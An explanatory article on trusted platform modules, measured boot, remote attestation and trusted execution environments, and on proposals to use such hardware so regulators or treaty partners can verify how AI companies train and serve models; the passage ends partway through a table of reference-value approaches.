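# Trusted platform modules and the outside verification of AI development: what they could prove and what is in use

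## What a trusted platform module records and proves

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, or firmware or software doing the same job, that holds cryptographic keys and a tamper-evident record of what a computer loaded as it started. The TPM can sign that record so that someone can check it remotely. PCs and servers commonly contain one. In everyday use, it releases the key to an encrypted disk only if nobody has altered the start-up software, or helps a company's network admit only the company's own unmodified laptops.

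Researchers, AI companies and policy institutes have proposed a more ambitious use. A regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner could use the same hardware, and related security features in processors and AI chips, to obtain evidence of how a company trains its AI models and which models it serves. How much this could achieve depends first on what a TPM records, who vouches for the record, and how much a valid signature proves.

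### Origins

In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) succeeded it in 2003 and has maintained the TPM specification since. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) traces the design to the malware of the late 1990s. Antivirus programs ran at the same privilege level as malware, so malware could switch them off, and software cannot reliably verify itself. The record of what had run therefore had to be kept outside the computer's main memory. TCG also wanted the module to add a dollar or less to the cost of a PC. The resulting chip is passive. It acts only on commands from the software on the machine, so it records only what that software sends it.

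IBM put the first hardware based on the specification into a ThinkPad laptop in 2002. By July 2007 almost all of the US Department of Defense required a TPM in every new PC, and Windows 11 now requires one that meets version 2.0 of the standard. The latest release on TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library* page is version 185, from March 2026. In 2013, according to Osborn and Challener, Russia banned TPMs, and China had its own variant with Chinese algorithms, which Dell and Lenovo installed in the machines they sold there.

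The technology drew opposition from the start. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, called it "treacherous computing", because a chip whose keys the owner cannot reach might make a computer disobey its owner. Ross Anderson, a cryptographer at Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power, including the ability to censor documents remotely or lock customers into one word processor. Some critics asked for an "owner override", which would let a physically present owner make the machine sign a false record, such as one naming a different web browser from the one it was running. TCG's members refused because nobody elsewhere could then rely on the signature. That refusal makes the technology useful for outside verification of an AI company, since the company whose claims are in doubt also operates the machines.

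### Measured boot and the extend rule

A trusted platform module relies mainly on two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, and for a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement about a key, such as a manufacturer's statement that a given public key belongs to a chip it made.

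In TPM usage, a measurement is a hash of software, configuration or data that the computer takes before using it. When a server powers on, its processor first runs a small block of code at a fixed location, called the core root of trust for measurement. That code hashes the main firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and only then hands over control. The firmware sets up memory and devices, hashes the boot loader and sends that hash too. The boot loader, a short program that finds the operating system, does the same for the kernel, the operating system's core, and the kernel can measure the programs it starts. In this process, called measured boot, each stage measures the next before running it, so a tampered stage's hash reaches the TPM before that stage can interfere.

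Secure boot is a separate mechanism, often present on the same machine, in which the firmware checks the boot loader's signature and refuses to run it if the check fails. Measured boot does not block any software from running. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows a platform to enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately, and whoever reads the report judges whether the state is acceptable.

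The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), typically 24 of them, each the size of one hash. Software cannot set a PCR to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register with a new measurement, and the TPM then computes

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. The register stays the same size however many measurements go into it.

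As an example with small numbers, suppose the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel are 412, 87 and 655. Instead of a real hash, H multiplies the old register value by 31, adds the measurement and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. The register starts at 0.

| Start-up sequence | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 412, loader 87, kernel 655 | 412 | 895 | 484 |
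| Altered loader: 412, 88, 655 | 412 | 896 | 515 |
| Loader and kernel swapped: 412, 655, 87 | 412 | 466 | 575 |

Changing one component by one unit raises the final value from 484 to 515, and recording the same three measurements in a different order gives 575.

The toy rule has a weakness that a real hash function does not. In the second row, the register stands at 896 when the altered loader takes control and has to measure the kernel. If the loader sends a false measurement of 624, the register changes to 484, the value of a clean start. With SHA-256, an attacker would need on the order of 2^256 attempts to do the same. The altered loader can still send a false measurement of the kernel, but it cannot remove its own measurement, which the firmware sent before the loader ran.

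All of this depends on the first block of code, which nothing measures before it runs. TCG calls such a component a "root of trust" and defines it as one whose misbehaviour cannot be detected. Trust in it therefore has to come from outside assurance, such as write-protected memory or a manufacturer's certificate.

By convention, different PCRs hold different classes of measurement, so that an operator can update one class without disturbing the others. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) of Juniper, Cisco and the US National Security Agency, is among the fullest public accounts of how to check routers and similar equipment. In its layout, PCR 0 covers the firmware, PCR 4 the boot loader, PCR 7 the keys and settings of secure boot, and PCR 10 whatever the operating system measures once it is running.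 Fedorkow and colleagues also advise against older TPM 1.2 chips, which support only the SHA-1 hash function. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, known as collisions. An attacker who could make a malicious file with the same hash as an approved one would go undetected.

A TPM can also seal a key, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only while chosen PCRs hold chosen values. Microsoft's BitLocker protects disks this way, without any outside verifier.

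### Keys, quotes and the event log

A remote verifier can trust a register value only if the TPM has signed it, and only as far as the verifier has reason to believe that the signing key is inside a genuine TPM. That reason starts with the endorsement key, which each TPM derives from a secret seed that is, for practical purposes, unique to it. The TPM's manufacturer can issue a certificate for the public half of this key, and everything that relies on that certificate depends on who controls the manufacturer's own keys. In a second certificate, the computer's maker can certify that the TPM is in a particular machine and properly connected to the code that takes the first measurement.

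A TPM signs reports about PCRs with an attestation key, not its endorsement key. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, points out that the TPM has to generate this key separately, and that the verifier must then establish that both keys belong to the same TPM. The keys are separate partly to protect privacy. An endorsement key works like a permanent serial number, so if every report carried it, anyone collecting reports could link a user's activities.

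In TCG's procedure for linking an attestation key to an endorsement key, a certificate authority encrypts a secret challenge with the public endorsement key and binds it to the identity of the attestation key. The TPM releases the challenge only if it holds both keys. Once the authority receives the correct answer, it certifies the attestation key. Where privacy matters less, as with network equipment, the manufacturer can certify an attestation key at the factory.

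A further restriction on the attestation key prevents forgery. Every statement that a TPM generates about its own contents begins with a fixed marker value. If software on the host submits a message that begins with this marker, the TPM will not sign it with the attestation key. An operator with complete control of the operating system therefore cannot get a genuine signature on a false report they have written.

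The check itself has four steps:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it with a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
2. The TPM combines a hash of those PCR values with the nonce and signs the result with the attestation key. This signed statement is the quote.
3. The machine returns the quote along with its event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, then the nonce, then whether the log accounts for the PCR values, and finally whether it accepts the software in the log.

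The nonce prevents an operator from saving a quote from a clean start, rebooting into other software and continuing to send the old quote. Even with a nonce, a compromised machine might forward it to a clean machine and return that machine's quote as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues counter this by requiring the certificate for the attestation key to carry the same serial number as the certificate that identifies the device. They acknowledge that a thief who moves a TPM into a counterfeit machine may defeat this check, and recommend physical protection.

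The event log is an ordinary file, kept by the machine, that lists the hash of each measurement and a note on what produced it. The file is unsigned, but the verifier can check it against the signed PCR. To do this, the verifier takes the register's starting value, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn and compares the result with the PCR. If an entry is missing, edited or out of order, the two will not match. The verifier then compares each hash with its reference values, the list of measurements it accepts as good, which somebody has to compile and keep current.

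Early start-up runs the same code in the same order every time, so one known value per register may be enough to verify it, with the log needed only for diagnosis. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client software, notes, however, that an operating system does not always load its modules in the same order, so two machines with identical software can have different PCR values. The verifier then has to check the log entry by entry.

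Replaying the log can show that its entries match the registers, but not that the machine measured everything it should have. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) examined this gap by running operating systems in virtual machines with a software TPM and recording every command between the operating system and the TPM, which produced a record independent of the event log. The study covered Linux systems built on versions 245 to 258 of systemd, a widely used program that starts and manages services. These versions were released between 2020 and 2025. Measurement practice varied widely and changed without documentation. In setups with an encrypted main disk, inconsistent measurements made remote attestation ineffective. These problems came from ordinary software faults, without any attacker. A verifier who takes a matching log as a complete account of the start-up would be trusting code that its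 own developers had not fully described.

### Physical, firmware and virtual TPMs

The specification defines what a TPM does but not how it is built. Different implementations look the same to software, but they matter to a verifier because the implementation affects who could have falsified the quote.

A physical TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. A verifier who relies on one has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the company that built the computer. The chip has its own processor and memory, and a compromised operating system can reach it only through its defined commands. But the wires between the chip and the motherboard are exposed. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks in which someone with physical access resets the chip and feeds it false measurements. The building's owner can do this, but a remote hacker cannot.

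A firmware TPM runs on the computer's main processor, in a special mode that the operating system cannot enter at will, so the verifier relies on the processor manufacturer and its firmware. Raj, Saroiu and colleagues built one on ARM processors and reported in *fTPM* that its security guarantees were similar to those of a dedicated chip. A firmware TPM has no exposed wires to probe, though Lacko and Švenda note attacks that manipulate the processor's power supply. Some newer designs, such as Microsoft's Pluton, put the TPM hardware inside the processor package, so an attacker would have to take the casing apart to reach the connection between the TPM and the processor.

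Cloud computing needed a third kind of TPM, the virtual TPM (vTPM), because one physical server may host many virtual machines that cannot safely share a chip. Berger, Cáceres and colleagues described one in *vTPM* (2006) and observed that outsiders would have to trust more software than they would with a hardware TPM. That software includes the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages the virtual machines, and in a public cloud the provider runs it. In *SoK* (2025), a study of cloud security offerings, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues add that a virtual TPM typically keeps its permanent memory in a file on the host. Encryption may hide the file's contents but does not by itself stop someone from corrupting the file or restoring an older copy.

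According to *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024), the security of the virtual TPMs from Google, Microsoft and Amazon depends on the providers. A customer worried about intruders may find that acceptable. But if the cloud provider is also the AI developer under inspection, or its close business partner, a quote from such a TPM proves little more than the company's own statement would. Narayanan (2023), in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, instead ran the virtual TPM inside a hardware-protected area of an AMD processor, gave each virtual machine its own instance and kept no permanent state on the host. The verifier then relies on AMD rather than the provider.

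### TPMs and trusted execution environments

The protected area in Narayanan's design is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which, unlike a TPM, protects a program while it runs. A TPM reports what a computer loaded but does not control the computation that follows, so an administrator can read a running program's memory or copy out its data without changing any PCR. In a TEE, the processor isolates the running code and data, usually by encrypting their memory, so that the operating system and the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. The processor also measures what went into the protected area at launch and signs a report on it, with a nonce, using a key that can be traced to the processor's manufacturer.

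Intel's SGX, an early version, protects a single application. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and developers can run existing software in it without rewriting it. The operator can still switch the virtual machine off. Some AI chips now offer similar protection and attestation.

Eisoldt and colleagues describe how the reports differ in coverage. Intel TDX keeps one measurement of the initial state and four registers that software can extend after launch, much like PCRs. These registers typically cover the firmware, the kernel, the start-up settings and later events. An AMD SEV-SNP report contains a launch measurement that typically covers only the virtual firmware, so a valid report may not identify the operating system. One remedy is to place hashes of the kernel and its start-up settings inside the firmware image, so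 that the launch measurement covers them too. Another is to run a virtual TPM inside the protected area and use it for measured boot.

A customer who buys a confidential virtual machine may still have to trust the cloud provider, although the technology is meant to make that trust unnecessary. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervened in the attestation process.

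Proposals for AI verification draw on both technologies, and "TPM-style hardware" covers both. "TPM" on its own means the chip or its firmware or virtual equivalent.

### Identity, behaviour and time

A measurement from a TPM or a TEE identifies software but doesn't show that the software behaves well. Fedorkow and colleagues say that attestation can establish that a known package is in use and unaltered, but that the owner must decide whether it is the right package. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes the same point about TEEs. If the attested program sends all its data to another server, the data is no longer confidential, even though the hardware has worked as designed. Someone still has to read the source code or test the program, and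 then confirm that the hash in the report matches what they examined.

The other limit is that a quote describes only what the machine had loaded by the last measurement. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture narrows this gap by continuing to measure programs as they start. But an attacker who exploits a bug in a program already in memory can change what it does without loading a new file, so the registers stay the same. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of running software from their procedure and describe it as a problem that many researchers are still working on.

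TCG's specification lets software add measurements of anything meaningful to the record, including data as well as programs. A training program could therefore, in principle, send the TPM a hash of its dataset when it starts and a hash of the finished model when it ends. The quote would then prove which hashes the program sent. To know that those hashes match the files the program actually used, the verifier would need to have examined the program beforehand.

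## What outsiders want to check about AI development, and why hardware was proposed

A training program can send a TPM the hash of its dataset, but the hash is useful to a verifier only if some rule or promise concerns that dataset. Proposals for outside verification therefore start from the claims to be checked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy institute RAND, divides the verifier's task in two. The verifier has to confirm that declared computation was what the company or state claimed, including the results of any tests on the model. It also has to confirm that nobody carried out large undeclared computations, in known data centres or hidden ones. "Large" here means using thousands of high-end AI chips for several months.

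Baker and colleagues judge a verification scheme by its weakest check, because someone who wants to break the rules will look for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scheme would catch a false training record 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A determined violator would build the hidden data centre, so the scheme's chance of catching them is 20%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this rule of thumb does not account for small violations spread across several routes.

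### The claims and the existing evidence

Regulators ask how much computation, or compute, went into a training run because they treat it as a rough proxy for what the model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would pass that mark in about 29 days. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reports that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures from developers themselves and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

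Cloud providers' billing records offer a partial check. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the compute used, but they don't show how much of that capacity the customer used. They also leave out machines that a developer owns. Even an honest developer may struggle to give a comparable figure. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that no standard existed for counting compute when a project mixes types of hardware, uses different numerical precisions or builds on a model someone else trained.

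Outsiders also want to check what data and code went into the training run. The 2023 US order had a separate reporting rule for models trained on biological sequence data, and parties to a treaty might restrict training on weapons data. The usual evidence is the developer's own documentation and logs. An auditor could read the code and sample the data, but would see some of the company's most valuable secrets and would still have to trust the company that the run used only those files.

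Governments, and companies that build on someone else's model, also want to know whether the developer ran a safety evaluation on the model it released. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is of little use if the developer tested one version and released another. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), examined the evaluation tools that Amazon, Google and OpenAI had built for customers and found that none of the tools cryptographically signed its results.

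Customers of an AI service may want to check that they are getting the model they paid for. Brundage and colleagues raised the possibility of a cloud service quietly running a less powerful model than it advertised. A country promised access to a leading model under an international agreement would have the same worry, and a regulator may want to know whether the company still applies the safeguards it described. Without hardware evidence, an outsider can send the service test questions and compare the answers, but Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest operator might recognise the tests and answer them differently. Outsiders also can't test a deployment that is closed to the public, such as one used for a large disinformation operation.

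The hardest claim to check is that no undeclared training runs took place. It matters to domestic regulators, but most of all to treaty partners, since each would fear that a rival was continuing in secret. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, an openly released language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have hidden the run by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Evidence of undeclared work comes from satellite images, electricity use, chip sales, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Power readings can reveal a large cluster but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would cause false alarms. A TPM quote helps little because it describes only the machine that signed it.

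### Five ways of checking

Self-reporting is the cheapest method, but it reveals only what the developer chooses to publish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, lists self-reported evaluations as possible within a year but as providing "very little confidence" on their own. Signatures help somewhat. *Position* (2026), a paper on documentation standards for AI, proposes that independent auditors sign statements about the same hashed files that the developer's report refers to. An accuser could then prove that a claim is false rather than merely dispute it. The paper concedes, however, that signing bad data does not correct it.

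Inspectors can count chips, examine cabling and question staff, and treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons give them decades of precedent. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Baker and colleagues also stress that finding a data centre is far from enough to know what its machines are computing. To learn that, inspectors would need to see code and data, and companies and militaries have good reason to refuse that access.

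Rerunning the work gives more direct evidence. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and the verifier repeats randomly chosen segments and compares the results. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed such records, called "training transcripts", in 2023. Checking a sample takes less computing than repeating the whole run. If a developer has falsified 5% of the segments and the verifier reruns 60 of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If the developer has falsified only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 6%. The verifier also needs the model, data and code, so rival states would have to agree on a computing cluster that both trusted to handle them.

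A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. The verifier checks the mathematics and does not need to trust the operator's hardware. This suits the problem very well in principle, but Ansari reports in *Beyond Training* that while researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, the extra time and computation for the largest models are orders of magnitude more than a commercial service could tolerate.

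With hardware attestation, the machine does the work once, at close to normal speed, and signs a statement about it. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small image classifier inside a processor's protected area. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, about 5% longer than the 12.3 minutes it took outside that area, and the final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. One small model on an ordinary processor is weak evidence about training at the largest scale, but the overhead is far smaller than that of zero-knowledge proofs.

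| Method | Cost | Secrets exposed | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Very low | Only what the developer publishes | The developer |
| Inspection | High in labour, and intermittent | Potentially many, if inspectors see code and data | That inspectors see everything relevant and that nothing changes between visits |
| Rerunning | A share of the original compute, plus a trusted cluster | Model, data and code, to the trusted cluster | The cluster, and that the sample is large enough |
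| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prohibitive for the largest models | Almost nothing beyond the claim | The cryptography, and that the proof concerns the right model |
| Hardware attestation | Low to run, high to secure against the operator | Hashes and agreed results | The chip's manufacturer, the measured software and the physical security of the machine |

Hardware is appealing because it could be cheap to run and protect secrets without requiring the verifier to believe the developer. The verifier must still trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of a machine that the developer controls. Hardware can also be combined with other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which a TEE hashes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, when the developer evaluates the model and again when the developer deploys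 it. The verifier reruns parts of the training to confirm that the declared run produced the same weights. The paper estimates that this scheme is one to four years away and notes that developers could do it without a TEE, though cheating would be easier.

### What researchers claimed for hardware

An April 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues developed the case for hardware. It grew out of a workshop the year before and had authors from OpenAI, Google, Intel and many universities. They thought AI companies' published ethics principles were too vague for outsiders to hold the companies to. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence could support or undermine. Users, regulators and academics could test such claims, as could developers who wanted to know that their competitors were not cutting corners.

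Brundage and colleagues described remote attestation as an established technique. TEEs, which they call secure enclaves, were already common on general-purpose processors, and researchers had tried them on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Chips designed specifically for machine learning had no equivalent. Each new chip design would need its own security work, which is expensive if the manufacturer makes few chips and soon replaces them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that industry and academia develop these features together, and that at least one AI laboratory measure in great detail the compute used in a single project. They saw particular promise in hardware that could guarantee that a model never leaves a given chip.

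By 2024 the argument had moved towards national security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was concerned with smuggled AI chips as well as future agreements on training. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that much of the necessary functionality was already widely used. Its examples included Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres and the TPMs that some multiplayer games use to detect cheating. But manufacturers had not designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could add this protection in 18 months to four years, and suggested first making chips "tamper-evident", so that inspectors could find signs of an attack.

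Under the CNAS proposal, a security module on the chip could also stop the chip from working unless the owner held a current licence. Later researchers designed chips specifically for this kind of governance. Attestation doesn't require the ability to disable a chip, and a company or country might let a chip report on it but refuse to let others switch the chip off.

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published a study on much the same subject. As Ansari summarises it, they found that Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, already had keys fused in at the factory, a secure boot process for its firmware, and attestation reports that a processor's TEE could check. It also had counters for operations and data transfers. But Nvidia had built the security features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they did not protect the chip from physical attack. The RAND researchers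 called for more work on keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip. OpenAI called for trusted computing on AI chips the same year, chiefly to protect its models from theft. That December CNAS (2024) urged the US government to fund the research directly and to promise chip firms that new export restrictions would not apply to products with an approved set of security features.

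*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) brought hardware-security researchers into the discussion through a workshop in August 2024. It separated three tasks that earlier reports had often combined. Compute accounting means signed readings from meters on the chip. Workload classification means telling AI training from other work by its pattern of activity. Detailed workload verification means proving something about the model or its data, for example that a developer ran a particular evaluation. Many of the meters already existed on modern GPUs. The H100 could encrypt traffic between itself and the host processor, but not over the fast links between GPUs that training a large model depends on. The paper listed two open research questions: attestation across many GPUs, and checking the dataset when each GPU processes only part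 of it. It also favoured mechanisms that could be added to chips already in use, since manufacturers were producing chips without them in growing numbers.

Two international studies followed in July 2025. In one, Baker and colleagues proposed six "layers" of evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to catch violations largely independently of the others. Some versions of the on-chip features were already common, and whistleblower programmes needed no new technology. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they found, but they expected that states could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until much more research was done.

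A team led from Oxford was somewhat more optimistic. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation at present, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their scheme works as follows:

1. As a data centre runs its computations, hardware there issues cryptographic commitments to the code and data involved. A commitment is a short string, much like a hash, that fixes the data without revealing it.
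2. The operator later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
3. The neutral data centre checks that the data matches the commitments and runs the verifier's tests, which may themselves be secret.
4. Only the results come out.

The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features (TEEs) of existing AI chips, or from new hardware that records everything crossing the network. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design and deploy the network hardware within months of concentrated work, whereas any new mechanism inside AI chips would take years to reach enough machines. Nobody had built the neutral data centre. The scheme assumes that inspectors have examined all the hardware and monitor it continuously, so it extends physical inspection rather than replacing it.

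Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who co-wrote *Secure, Governable Chips*, made a more commercial case in a talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Aarne argued that companies building AI data centres should treat the ability to prove things to outsiders as a security property to design for. Customers would have more reason to trust such a data centre, and its operator could continuously show regulators that it was meeting security requirements. Attestation already exists for processors, GPUs and network chips, but Aarne called it a "patchwork". Somebody would have to extend it to the whole building and combine it with access controls and cameras that outsiders could check. Aarne also asked for precise standards, because a government cannot require something, and states cannot agree on it, until somebody has specified it.

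These reports broadly agree that the building blocks exist and that securing them against their owner is unfinished. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports might suggest, because a small group of people wrote many of them. Brundage co-wrote both July 2025 studies, Kulp worked on the RAND study and two of the 2025 papers, and Aarne contributed to both the Oxford-led and CNAS reports.

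### Ansari's readiness ratings

The April 2026 survey by Ansari tried to put the proposals on one scale. It covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and gives each one or more of four ratings, adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or production systems exist.
- "Near-term" means that engineering remains but no basic research.
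- "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
- "Speculative" means that there is only a concept.

Ansari assigned the ratings alone, without an expert panel, using literature published between 2022 and 2026, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari acknowledges that unpublished work at chip manufacturers or intelligence agencies may be more advanced.

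Ansari rated using TEEs to attest AI workloads as "requires R&D", at least for AI chips and at the standard a regulator would need. This was mainly because the literature Ansari relied on reported that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs at once, while the largest training runs use thousands. Attackers could also infer protected data by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and a flaw in cryptography built into the hardware could mean replacing the hardware. Ansari rated physical inspection as "currently deployable" because it needs no new technology and has a long record in arms control.

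The two ratings measure how ready each method is, not how much it can establish. An inspector can already count the chips in a data centre, but cannot tell from the count which model the chips trained. The most demanding form of audit that Ansari discusses involves short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined it say it is not yet feasible.

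The rating for attestation is also less certain than it looks. The point about multiple GPUs comes from a 2024 paper on the H100 generation, which noted that Nvidia had suggested adding support in the next generation. Ansari rates remote attestation "near-term" where it builds on existing commercial hardware, and "requires R&D" only where it has to resist a state with physical access. Elsewhere, the survey lists TEE attestation among mechanisms for domestic regulation that are deployable or near-term, which does not fit its own table. A domestic regulator who can send inspectors and impose fines may be able to use attestation well before two rival states can.

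In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* used a similar scale to rate 20 mechanisms for models in service. This time a second person independently rated seven of them, agreeing with Ansari on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. *Beyond Training* rated TEE attestation "near-term". Ansari attributed the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology, since the hardware was on the market but Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer attested answers through their standard model interfaces.

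## Checking what software a server is running

To check a company's claim that an approved program hashed its training data or answers its customers, a verifier first needs evidence that a particular server was running that program. A TPM quote supplies part of this evidence, but somebody also has to enrol the machine, keep a list of acceptable software and decide what to do when a check fails. Large cloud operators already do all of this for their own machines, but outsiders mostly cannot, chiefly because they lack the list.

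### Roles and steps

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It calls the machine being checked the attester. A verifier checks the machine's evidence, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send the machine confidential data. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the machine can produce sound evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect. One organisation may fill several roles. In a check on an AI company, the company's server would be the attester and a regulator the relying party. The regulator could also be the verifier, or leave that to someone else.

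The procedure runs as follows:

1. Enrol the machine, by establishing that its attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM in a known server.
2. Send a fresh random number, receive the quote and event log, and replay the log.
3. Compare the measurements with the reference values.
4. Decide what follows from the result.
5. Repeat after every restart or software update.

The evidence can take two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A passport suits a company with many customers, because one check serves them all and they need only recognise the verifier's signature, but it may be out of date by the time someone reads it. A background check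 can be fresh every time, but it reveals the raw evidence to the relying party and fails if the verifier is offline.

### Enrolment and fresh evidence

A verifier enrolling servers can accept every machine whose TPM the manufacturer has certified, or only machines whose individual keys are on a list. Trusting the manufacturer takes less work. Birkholz and colleagues say that accepting only specific machines is often important because someone with physical possession of a machine can attack it in more ways, so a company may trust machines on its own premises but not identical ones elsewhere. A company with many machines can run its own certificate authority, which endorses only those it owns.

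The attestation key signs only quotes, so a server needs another key for its everyday connections. *Remote Attestation*, a practitioner's guide (Wisehart, 2026), describes a third key for this purpose that can sign anything. The operator usually seals this key to approved register values, so a server that restarts into unapproved software can no longer prove its identity to the rest of the network.

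Cloud customers usually have to work with a virtual TPM. In September 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched attestation based on one for its virtual machines (AWS, 2025). Before that, customers could configure a machine to shut out their own administrators but could not verify that a given machine had that configuration. AWS sets up the endorsement key when it creates the virtual machine. Its hypervisor signs the evidence, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. AWS also keeps PCR 0 and PCR 1, the registers for the earliest boot code, at constant values so that it can update that code safely.

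Because the values stay constant, customers' checks don't fail each time AWS changes its boot code, but the values also don't reveal the change. That matters little to a customer checking their own software, but a regulator checking the cloud provider would need quotes from the underlying physical servers.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to the fresh random number. A signed timestamp saves a round trip but needs a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. A third party can instead send the same changing identifier to many machines and verifiers at once, which reduces record-keeping in a large fleet but gives a less exact date. None of these methods ensures that the measurements are recent, so a quote signed in June may describe a start-up in March.

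Armada's *Hardware Attestation* describes the exchange on a physical server. The quote covers registers 0 to 11, which span everything from power-on to the operating system's kernel. A separate verification service replays the log, but a log that replays correctly can still be hard to interpret. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 post by an engineer who has worked on firmware security at Google, points out that the hashes do not cover the log's descriptions. Someone could change "loaded bootloader from partition 1" to something else and the log would still match the quote. For firmware, the entry often gives only a memory address and a size. Intel discloses some of its measurement methods only under confidentiality agreements, and Dell adds data to PCR 6 in undocumented formats. The log also omits anything the machine never measured, and reviewers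 have found the same gap in commercial AI services.

### Reference values

Checking a register is simple when it has only one approved value. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three versions of the small file system that Linux uses during start-up. These combine into 72 valid sets of register values for one model of server, or 360 for five models. If the verifier checks the log entry by entry instead, 12 approved hashes, one for each version of each component, cover all 72 combinations.

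Verifiers can choose among four approaches:

| Approach | What the verifier accepts | After a routine update | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Register values on a fixed list | Fails until someone updates the list | Practical only where one software image gives one value |
| Log policy | Logs whose entries all meet set rules | Fails only if the new component breaks a rule | Requires knowledge of each manufacturer's log format |
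| Signed baseline | Any values signed with a trusted key | Passes once the key's holder signs the new values | The key's holder decides what is acceptable |
| Identity only | Any enrolled TPM | Passes | Gives no evidence about software |

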